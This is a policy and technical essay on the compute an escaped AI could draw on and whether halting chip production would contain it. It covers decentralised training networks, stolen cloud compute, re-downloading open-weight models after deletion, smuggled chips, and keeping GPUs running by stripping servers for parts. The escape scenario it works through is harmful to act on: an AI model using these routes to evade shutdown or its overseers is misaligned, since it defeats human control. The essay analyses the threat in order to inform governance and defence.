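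Bittensor, another blockchain, rewards people for AI work. One of its divisions, Subnet 3, trained a language model called Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Participants needed only a registered number, which they could pass on to someone else, so Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 took part.

A program called the validator scored each participant's work by how much it improved the model, chose the best contributions for each round and used the scores to decide rewards. It could ignore a participant, but it couldn't switch off their machine.

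Yet the run depended on Cloudflare, a large American internet company, which could have suspended the storage accounts that participants used to exchange their work. Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Such hardware is more likely to be in a data centre than in a home, and some participants may well have rented it from a cloud provider. Suspending accounts could therefore have stopped much of this network, even though it had no central office to contact.

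### Why training suffers more than inference

Machines in many places can run a model much more easily than they can train one. In the simplest kind of shared training, each site works through its own batch of examples and then exchanges its proposed changes to the weights with the others, one number for every parameter. Epoch AI worked out how long this would take for DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each update involves sending and receiving, hence the 2:

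2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

8 days × 235,000 updates ≈ 5,000 years

Inference needs far less network traffic than training. If one site holds the whole model, only text goes in and out. If several sites hold different layers, each passes on a few thousand numbers per token, or 8,192 for Covenant-72B. A full exchange of changes to that model's weights during training would involve 72 billion numbers, almost nine million times as many.

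Split inference is slow because every token has to pass through all the sites in turn before the model can start on the next one. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer project that splits models across home GPUs, reaches up to six tokens a second with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. At that speed, an agent would need about 46 hours to write a million tokens. That is too slow for most businesses, but it might be fast enough for an AI with no customers. Companies can also pool machines they already own, which *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) presents as an alternative to renting from a large provider.

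Memory is the next obstacle. Each site that trains its own full copy of the model must store the weights and several other training values per parameter. Inference needs little beyond the weights, which can be stored in half a byte each.

Machines joining and leaving disrupt both training and inference, especially training. When a participant drops out of a training run, its unfinished work is lost and the others may have to wait. Covenant-72B's organisers dealt with this by keeping spare participants. On average, 24.4 were active at a time, and the validator used the work of 16.9 of them. In inference, losing a machine interrupts the copy of the model running on it, while separate copies elsewhere continue.

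Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site takes up to 500 training steps before exchanging anything, with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like having 1.5 times less compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre.

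Covenant-72B's participants took 30 steps between exchanges and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each one took 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for a full number:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Together with the 30 steps, this cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and spent 70 seconds on each exchange, so their chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

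Lidin and colleagues give a download speed of 500 megabits per second, which doesn't match the download time they measured. At that speed, fetching the compressed changes from 19 other participants, at about 2 gigabytes each, would take ten minutes. If the speed was really in megabytes, it would take 75 seconds, which is close to their measurement. That would mean a connection of 4 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres and rare in homes.

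### The largest models trained over the internet

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | Approved participants |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not stated | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in total; each round used the work of up to 20 | Anyone |
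| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines | Anyone |

Covenant-72B, the largest, answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. A Llama 2 model of similar size scored 65.6 percent. Consilience scored 24.2 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. A model that matches a 2023 model in 2026 isn't much of a threat by itself. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B a standard model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

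A common rule of thumb for the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23

That is about 200 times less than the 10^26 operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

Pluralis-8B is smaller but is better evidence about home computers. It was trained over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, which joined and left during the run. Pluralis Research reports in *Agora* (2026) that each participant held only one part of the model and nobody ever had all the weights, so an investigator who seized one machine would have got only a fragment. But such a model stops working if everyone holding a particular part leaves.

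The Covenant record has stood since March. Subnet 3 has since switched to a contest in which participants separately tried to improve the current best version of a model. The contest produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* after 70 days and 2,163 head-to-head comparisons. The model has a seventh of Covenant-72B's parameters.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for the leading developers. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract enough machines to keep growing this fast, and expects them to stay behind the leading developers for the rest of the decade.

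Reinforcement learning may suit these networks better. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference, and separate machines can make them without waiting for each other. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. An AI that started from a strong open-weight model could try the same, and it would skip pretraining, the stage that slow connections hamper most.

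### Stolen compute

People who steal compute have mostly used it to mine cryptocurrency. Google reported in *Threat Horizons* (November 2021) that thieves had used 86 percent of 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud for mining. Sysdig, a security company, estimated in its *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* that one group had earned about $8,100 from mining, while its victims ran up cloud bills of about $430,000. At Hyperstack's prices, $430,000 would rent 32 H100s for about nine months.

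But an AI couldn't have used most of those machines. Thieves usually mine Monero, a currency designed for ordinary processors, so they have rarely needed accelerators. The same is true of botnets such as TrickBot, whose million infected computers were mostly office and home PCs. Accelerators are scarcer, and their owners watch them more closely because each idle hour costs money. Someone would probably notice within days that a server with eight accelerators was missing, if only from the bill.

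### Open-weight models

A closed model that escapes has to take its weights along or steal them again. But if an AI runs on an open-weight model and the provider wipes the disks, a helper or another copy of the AI can download the same weights from a public website. The AI's own files, such as its instructions, notes and passwords, are usually small and easy to back up.

How dangerous this is depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and the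 gap will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's hacking tests, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

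These comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released, so downloadable models are further behind the most capable systems than the comparisons show. But an AI doesn't need the most capable system to cause trouble. If the pattern holds, once a publicly available closed model can break into a hospital's network without help, governments and providers will have about half a year before anyone can download one that is just as good at it.

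## What does a halt to chip deliveries achieve?

An AI running outside the large clouds still needs accelerators, and a few manufacturers make nearly all of them. A halt to their deliveries would leave existing chips working, so its effect depends on how fast the world's supply is growing and how many chips are already on the way.

### Where production can stop

A foundry makes processors on silicon discs called wafers. Once these processors are packaged, an assembler builds them into servers. Epoch AI estimates how many weeks before a chip's sale each manufacturing step takes place. If a step stopped, deliveries would continue for roughly that many weeks.

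| Step | Main companies | Delay before customers notice a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sale by the chip designer | Nvidia (over 60% of computing capacity), then Google and Amazon | None |
| Server assembly | Foxconn (about 40% of AI servers, by its own count), Quanta, Wistron | Days or weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (nearly all) | About 8 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (57%), Samsung (22%), Micron (21%) | 8 to 16 weeks |
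| Processor wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | About 10 weeks |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML (all) | A year or more |

The memory shares are for the third quarter of 2025. The 10-week wafer figure starts when a wafer leaves the foundry, and another Epoch AI analysis assumes 16 weeks. If TSMC started no new wafers but finished those already in its factories, which takes about three months, deliveries could continue for about five months.

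Stocks of finished chips add to the delay. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at what they cost to make. Production costs are about 25 cents of every dollar of Nvidia's sales, so those goods would have sold for about $35 billion, roughly seven weeks of sales at the time. A government that wanted an immediate halt would therefore have to forbid the sale of chips as well as their production.

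Advanced packaging is the best place to stop AI chips without stopping most other chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025, and a similar share of high-bandwidth memory by value. They used only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers, so closing TSMC's advanced wafer lines would mostly affect phones, laptops and other products. Chipmakers couldn't get around a packaging halt by switching to ordinary packaging, which Epoch AI says can't fit enough connections between the processor and its memory.

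Halting deliveries from ASML would take the longest to have any effect, because foundries would keep the machines they already own. It would limit how many new factories they could equip.

A voluntary halt is unlikely because Nvidia would lose so much money. It took in $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, almost as much as in all of its 2025 financial year. Its commitments to suppliers rose to $390 billion, from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A halt would leave Nvidia owing much of that money for parts it couldn't sell.

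### The stock and the flow

The installed stock is all the accelerators already delivered and working. The flow is what manufacturers add to it each year:

stock next year = stock today + chips delivered − chips retired

If the world's stock of compute doubled every year, it would grow eightfold in three years. A complete halt to chip deliveries would hold it at today's level, so after three years the world would have an eighth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

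The actual growth rate has been higher than that. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed since 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter rose about sixfold. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total stock grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

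| Yearly growth | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2-fold (example) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 2.6-fold (past year) | 100 | 260 | 676 | 1,758 |
| 3.3-fold (average since 2022) | 100 | 330 | 1,089 | 3,594 |

At the past year's rate, a three-year halt would leave the world with about an eighteenth of the compute it would otherwise have.

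Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that customers take three months to install new chips. An earlier count, described in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), was just over 15 million. Those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

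At 2.6-fold growth, the 20 million would become about 52 million by the end of 2026, and about 41 million of them would be running. These are extrapolations from uncertain numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

A halt wouldn't hold the stock at exactly 100 either, because chips already sold or in production would still arrive. Suppose TSMC stopped packaging AI chips at the end of 2026, and sales had been growing at the same rate until then:

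| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Running | 41 million |
| Sold but not yet installed | 11 million |
| Already in packaging or later steps | 8 million |
| Total once everything is installed | 60 million |

The stock of running chips would grow by almost half over the next five months before levelling off. If governments also banned sales from that day, it would stop at 52 million, still 27 percent more than at the start.

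When the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, 62 percent of the chips are less than a year old, so after a halt, wear would probably take years to shrink the stock much.

If chip deliveries halted, the existing stock would still be far larger than an AI would need to grow from eight accelerators to 8,000, since 8,000 H100s are about 0.02 percent of the 41 million. Renting them would become harder, because owners who couldn't buy more chips would charge higher prices and have fewer to spare. The AI could outbid other customers if it had the money, and a government would need the cloud providers' help to prevent this. A halt would be a much greater obstacle to an AI that needed millions of accelerators, for example to train a far larger successor.

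### Better software on the same chips

A halt to deliveries doesn't stop people, or AI systems, from finding ways to do more with the chips they have. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so getting the same result a year later takes about a sixth as much compute.

Growth in hardware and in efficiency multiply:

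without a halt: 2.6 × 6 ≈ 16-fold a year

with a halt: 1 × 6 = 6-fold a year

After three years of a halt, better methods would let today's chips do work that would take 216 times as many chips with today's methods. Developers would be able to do much less than they could have without the halt, but far more than when it began.

The sixfold rate probably wouldn't last through a long halt. Ho and colleagues measured it while the supply of chips was growing quickly, and researchers need chips to test new methods. Nobody knows how much progress would slow if researchers had to share a fixed number of chips. AI systems now do a growing part of this research, and they would have to run on the same chips as the experiments.

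An owner can run a bigger model on the same accelerators without a new training method by storing the weights in fewer bytes, as Kimi K3's developer did.

A halt would hold back the ability to run models more than the count of operations suggests. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while operations per second had grown 2.6-fold. The capacity index also counts memory and the speed of the links between chips, and without new deliveries owners would miss out on improvements in those too.

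Existing hardware can still support a great many agents. A report described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* estimates that nearly 2 billion could soon exist, at the upper bound, if they run on cheap models.

Efficiency gains create the same problem for legal limits on training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect any fixed limit on the number of operations used to train a model to become outdated, and they suggest lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. Governments can lower a legal limit with a new rule, but to reduce the computing power customers already have, they would have to confiscate chips or switch them off.

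### US controls on China

US export restrictions have partly halted chip deliveries to China since October 2022. Each restriction has limited some measure of the hardware, and Nvidia has responded with chips that stay below the limit.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold China versions with slower links between chips, the A800 and H800 |
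| October 2023 | Licence needed for those versions too | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on H20 stock and orders |
| July 2025 | Government says it will grant H20 licences | Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the stronger H200 | Nvidia still expected no Chinese data-centre chip sales in its November 2026 forecast |

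Chinese companies bought what they could before each restriction took effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, two months before the second round of controls. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. A government that announces a halt in advance, or lets news of it leak, gives buyers time to stockpile chips.

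Nvidia's H20 chip shows how quickly a ban on sales can work. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter when the rule came in, and then couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. The ban blocked chips that were already finished, whereas halting production at the foundry would have taken months to affect deliveries. The ban was also easy to reverse. The US government changed its policy after about three months, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

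The H20 also shows why a limit on speed may do little against a rogue AI. Its TPP score is 2,368, about 15 percent of an H100's, but it has 96 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100s in Hyperstack's recipe. So 17 H20s could hold Kimi K3's weights, which would take 20 of those H100s. The H20's lower speed might not matter to an AI that has only one copy to run and no customers.

Nvidia has had more trouble selling the H200 than making it. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers. If sales to China were blocked again, Nvidia could sell these chips elsewhere, which it couldn't easily do with the H20. A halt aimed at one country can therefore increase the supply in others.

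Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap in models is much smaller, with China's best about three months behind the American ones on Raschka's index.

The controls have probably reduced China's share of compute, though nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without them. The controls haven't kept Chinese developers from building strong models, partly because those developers could rent chips abroad, which US rules largely allowed until November 2026, and learn from published research.

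### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 amount to between 1.5 and 8 percent of all chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. They may outnumber the chips that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia. Stewart describes a separate analysis of trade records, which suggests that $3 billion of chips went to China through Malaysia alone, or about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

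Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was reluctant to accept that the company's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

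*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators from both parties pressed Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was sending chips on to China. He said that Nvidia had introduced a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

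It is unclear from Huang's account how much Nvidia could have known. The company has a commercial reason not to look too closely at a large buyer, and he was testifying while Congress investigated those sales. But his admission is hard to dismiss because it goes against Nvidia's interest.

Smuggling matters even more for an AI that needs only a few chips. China's developers want hundreds of thousands of accelerators, so even a large smuggling trade leaves them short. But a ban on selling to one buyer is unlikely to stop someone who needs only 32 cards, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3. If 1 percent of the roughly 32 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 reached buyers who should not have had them, those chips could run 10,000 copies.

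Smugglers get their chips by diverting legal shipments. If nobody made new chips for anyone, they could only trade in those that already existed.

### The chip production moratorium

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes a worldwide pause in making new AI chips, mainly to keep developers from building dangerous systems in the first place. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

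One argument for a halt is that the world may not yet have enough compute to produce dangerous AI. Its proponents cite forecasts that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If progress depends on that growth, stopping it would delay the danger, perhaps by decades.

Barnett and colleagues consider a production halt more practical than most controls because a few dozen large, expensive and fragile factories make the advanced chips. Rival countries could check for themselves that a factory had shut, using satellite images or its electricity use, without having to let foreign inspectors see what their own data centres were computing. Barnett and colleagues think one country might even impose the halt alone as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to agree on one.

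They rate verifiably shutting down chip factories and watching for new ones as technically ready. They rate restricting the supply of chipmaking equipment and inspecting factories from the inside as less ready.

The weakest part of the proposal is its timing, as Barnett and colleagues partly concede when they write that its effect depends on how soon governments act. They published it in July 2025. At the measured growth rate, the stock of AI chips has nearly quadrupled since then. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, about a quarter of one percent of the chips now running, could perform 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed for training, in 12 days at full speed:

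10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 990 trillion per second) ≈ 1 million seconds ≈ 12 days

A halt to chip deliveries starting today would leave developers with ample compute to train models as strong as many current ones. It could still prevent them from training models that need far more compute.

Their claim about decades depends on how much algorithms would improve during the halt. Barnett and colleagues describe restrictions on algorithmic research as helpful but possibly unnecessary. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, better algorithms would make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips in about two and a half years. For this to take two decades instead, the gains would have to fall from sixfold a year to about 26 percent a year. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow researchers down, but there is little evidence that it would slow them that much.

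Al Ramiah and colleagues also include limits on chip production in their plan for a pause, but they don't think such limits could work alone. They would combine the limits with controls built into the hardware and a system for tracking chips and their users. This combination seems more realistic than production limits alone, because the world already has tens of millions of accelerators.

A production halt would also affect much more than AI. Satellites can show whether a factory is running, but not whether it is making AI accelerators or phone processors. Governments could close all the advanced factories, which would be easy to verify but would stop production of many ordinary devices. They could instead close only the packaging lines for AI chips, which would spare most other products but require inspectors to check that other plants weren't doing the same work.

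Taiwan would bear much of the cost because TSMC does most of this work there. Barnett and colleagues don't explain how another country would carry out the halt alone if Taiwan refused. The United States could threaten to withhold equipment, software or military support. China has none of that leverage and might well see a shutdown under American pressure as an attempt to preserve the American lead in compute, since most installed chips are in the United States.

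Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI and delay some of its benefits. They argue that waiting would be worse, because controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more intrusive measures and might not be possible.

They don't include a production halt in their separate list of emergency measures for an AI that has already escaped. That list starts with finding the hardware the AI is using and making it harder for the AI to open accounts or earn money. If the AI has spread to personal computers, they suggest studying last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

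## How long do installed chips last without parts and repair?

Installed accelerators keep running after deliveries stop, but some break every year. Owners normally get a replacement from the manufacturer or buy a new part. If manufacturers also withheld parts and repairs, the number of working chips would fall at the rate chips fail permanently. Permanent failures are much rarer than reported failures suggest, because most faults don't destroy any hardware.

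### What keeps a cluster working

An H100 server typically has eight GPUs on a tray, plus ordinary processors, memory, network switches, a motherboard and many cables. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its machines. Each machine has over 100 parts that a technician can replace on site, and one bad part stops the whole machine. Monitoring software takes the machine offline, tests run for many hours, and a program predicts which part is at fault. A technician then tries a repair, and the tests start again. Often the technician only has to unplug a part and plug it back in, but an AI would still need a human to do this.

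| Part | Who can supply a new one |
|---|---|
| GPU module, with processor and high-bandwidth memory in one package | Only the chip's designer |
| Switches that link the GPUs inside a server | For Nvidia's GPUs, only Nvidia |
| GPU firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Only the designer, because the chip checks its signature |
| Server memory, disks, ordinary processors, power supplies | Several manufacturers |
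| Fans, pumps and other cooling parts | Many manufacturers |
| Network cards, cables and switches | Several manufacturers, including Nvidia |

A halt aimed at AI chips would therefore cut off supplies of the parts in the table's first three rows, while owners could still buy the rest. High-bandwidth memory is the hardest part to replace, because a data centre can't simply swap a bad stack as it would a memory module in an ordinary server. The chips do have some spare memory built in, and Nvidia's A100 can replace up to 512 faulty memory rows with unused ones.

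Firmware matters mainly when it has a bug. At Meta, a firmware fault that left disks unable to save anything caused a growing number of disk failures. An owner without vendor support would have to live with such a fault or work around it. For example, AWS recommends switching off a small control processor on Nvidia's A100s that caused many failures on one university system.

### Faults that a restart cures

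*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs. The cluster still spent 97 percent of the time doing useful training. If each failure had destroyed a chip, all 9,600 would have been gone in about three weeks.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites two measurements of the share that go away when the operator restarts the program on the same hardware. The share was 22.7 percent across 19 large ByteDance training jobs and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Both figures leave out faults that need a GPU reset, which also requires only time, so the share of failures that leave the chips usable is higher.

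An AI that only runs copies of itself would use its chips for inference. There is less evidence on how long chips last under inference, but it is encouraging for their owner. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks on a cluster with about 150 running copies of various models. Most failures left the GPUs usable, and faults that required a reset were rare.

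*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates failures that a restart can fix from those that need new parts, though in a much smaller system. The team ran a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model launched in 2018, for a year. A reset or restart fixed 50 of the 58 incidents they recorded. The other eight needed new hardware, but only one of the failed parts was a GPU. Five were ordinary processors and two were network cards.

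### How many chips fail for good?

Meta's account of training Llama 3 is the most widely quoted source on GPU failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days on 16,384 H100s, during which 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the job, about one every three hours. Meta put 148 of them down to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. (It gives the first group as 30.1 percent of the total, which would be 126, but the counts add up to 419 only with 148.) If every one of these had cost Meta a chip, the yearly loss would have been:

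(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

This is closer to a ceiling than an estimate, since Meta counted interruptions and some of those GPUs must have gone back to work.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 job had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPUs fell from the top cause to fourth, partly because Meta isolated malfunctioning ones aggressively, and memory became the top cause. The same calculation gives a yearly rate of about 3 percent for GPU and memory faults. Counting every fault in devices attached to the server's internal bus as a GPU fault raises it to 5 percent, but many of those faults were in disks.

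*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from the University of Illinois's Delta system. It reports 63,253 errors on 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, but a single GPU produced 99 percent of the errors in the largest category. Servicing a failed server took 0.3 hours on average, and a server stayed out of use only if a reset failed and staff had to replace the GPU. Six GPUs had serious memory errors, mostly during early testing, and Delta's staff probably replaced them. That is about 0.3 percent of the GPUs a year, not counting those replaced for other reasons.

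The longest record comes from Titan, a US government supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical analysis of its logs, finds 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, an earlier study, covers over 100,000 combined years of GPU operation. Dividing the failures by the years of operation gives a failure rate of about 4 percent a year, although the two studies may not cover exactly the same GPUs.

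Titan also had a real shortage of parts. In its first years it lost about one GPU a week. From 2015 the failures multiplied, and at the worst point Titan was losing 12 servers a day. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, trace the problem to a manufacturing fault on the card, which heat made worse. Nvidia had stopped making that model, so Titan's operators couldn't replace every GPU and used Nvidia's predictions to choose the ones most likely to fail. By July 2017 they had found or ordered enough to replace 9,500. Zimmer and colleagues put the remaining old cards at five failures a day among 9,188:

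5 × 365 ÷ 9,188 ≈ 20% a year

The replacements failed at about 4 percent a year.

| System | What the figure counts | Yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | GPUs with serious memory errors | 0.3% |
| Cao and colleagues' cluster | GPUs replaced | 0.8% |
| Meta, later job | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 3 to 5% |
| Titan, whole life | First failures | about 4% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 9% |
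| Titan, old cards in 2017 | Failures of servers with a defective card | 20% |

Two sources suggest higher rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30 percent of compute wears out each year, because Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, only 8 percent would have run for seven years without a failure, whereas *SSH-Net* counts 78 percent with no failure. Titan's operators removed many GPUs before they could fail, so 78 percent overstates how many would have lasted, but those removals can't explain the whole gap. The 2.8-year average may also leave out GPUs that never failed, which would make it too low.

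The other source, *ReviveMoE* (2026), is harder to dismiss. It relays a report from IBM that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, IBM would have lost between a fifth and almost half of its hardware in a year. The figure probably counts whole servers, which can fail when any one of 100 parts breaks, so most of the GPUs inside would still have worked.

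### The decay curve

If a fixed share r of the chips fails for good each year and nobody replaces them, then after t years:

share remaining = (1 − r)^t

| Yearly loss | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

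The evidence supports a failure rate of about 5 percent a year, and perhaps less. A 9 percent rate would require nearly every GPU interruption in the Llama 3 job to have permanently disabled the GPU. A 20 percent rate has occurred, but in one model with a defective card. The main uncertainty is how the rate changes with age. H100s have been on sale for only about four years, and Titan's GPUs ran well for more than two years before problems began, so a constant rate may be too optimistic for old chips.

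A halt at the end of 2026 would leave 60 million H100-equivalents. If 5 percent failed each year, 46 million would remain after five years, still more than were running on the first day. If 20 percent failed each year, about 20 million would remain, roughly what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

Owners now replace many GPUs long before they break. Cao and colleagues say data centres retire them after about three years to make room for newer models, and a used V100 now costs about $60. During a halt, owners would presumably keep their old chips or sell them for much more.

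### Stripping machines for parts

Losses hurt more when chips have to work in groups. At 5 percent a year, the chance that all eight GPUs in a server still work after five years is:

0.95^(8 × 5) ≈ 13%

If owners left broken servers as they were, 87 percent of servers would have at least one failed GPU by then, even though 77 percent of all GPUs still worked. Owners could fill nearly 77 percent of the servers by moving working GPUs out of broken ones. Moving GPUs is easy when each is a separate module, but harder with Nvidia's GB200, which puts two GPUs and an ordinary processor on one board, so a technician has to swap all three together.

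By the same arithmetic, an AI running on its own server with exactly eight GPUs and no spares would have a 13 percent chance of still having all eight after five years. With a second identical server to strip for parts, its chance of having at least eight working GPUs would rise above 99 percent. If GPUs failed at 20 percent a year, that chance would be about 12 percent, even with the second server. These odds assume that GPUs fail independently, but Titan's did not, because they shared a defect.

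Cao and colleagues prepared for failures by stress-testing the used GPUs before installing them and buying 10 percent extra. Without vendor support, they also needed their own expertise in diagnosis and repair. Their 128 GPUs have 2,048 GB of memory in total, more than Kimi K3's weights take up, and the cluster would cost about $22,000 to build today. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model ran far more slowly than on new hardware.

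Owners can also run their chips less hard. On Titan, GPUs at the top of a rack, where it was hottest, failed sooner and more often, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* likewise found that reliability depended on how well the heat escaped. Lowering a GPU's power limit keeps it cooler but slows it somewhat. None of these studies measured how many years this adds to a GPU's life. Delta's H100s went 4,114 hours between errors, against 67 for its older GPUs, and Cui and colleagues think light use is a likely reason. But the H100s had also been running for only a few months and differed in design.

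Titan's operators also steered large jobs towards the servers with new GPUs and sent small jobs, and jobs that needed no GPU, to the rest. An owner under a halt could similarly keep suspect chips for work that can tolerate a restart.

### Repairing banned chips in China

China is a test case for running chips without the manufacturer's maintenance, because US export rules bar Nvidia from repairing or replacing A100 and H100 GPUs there. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years.

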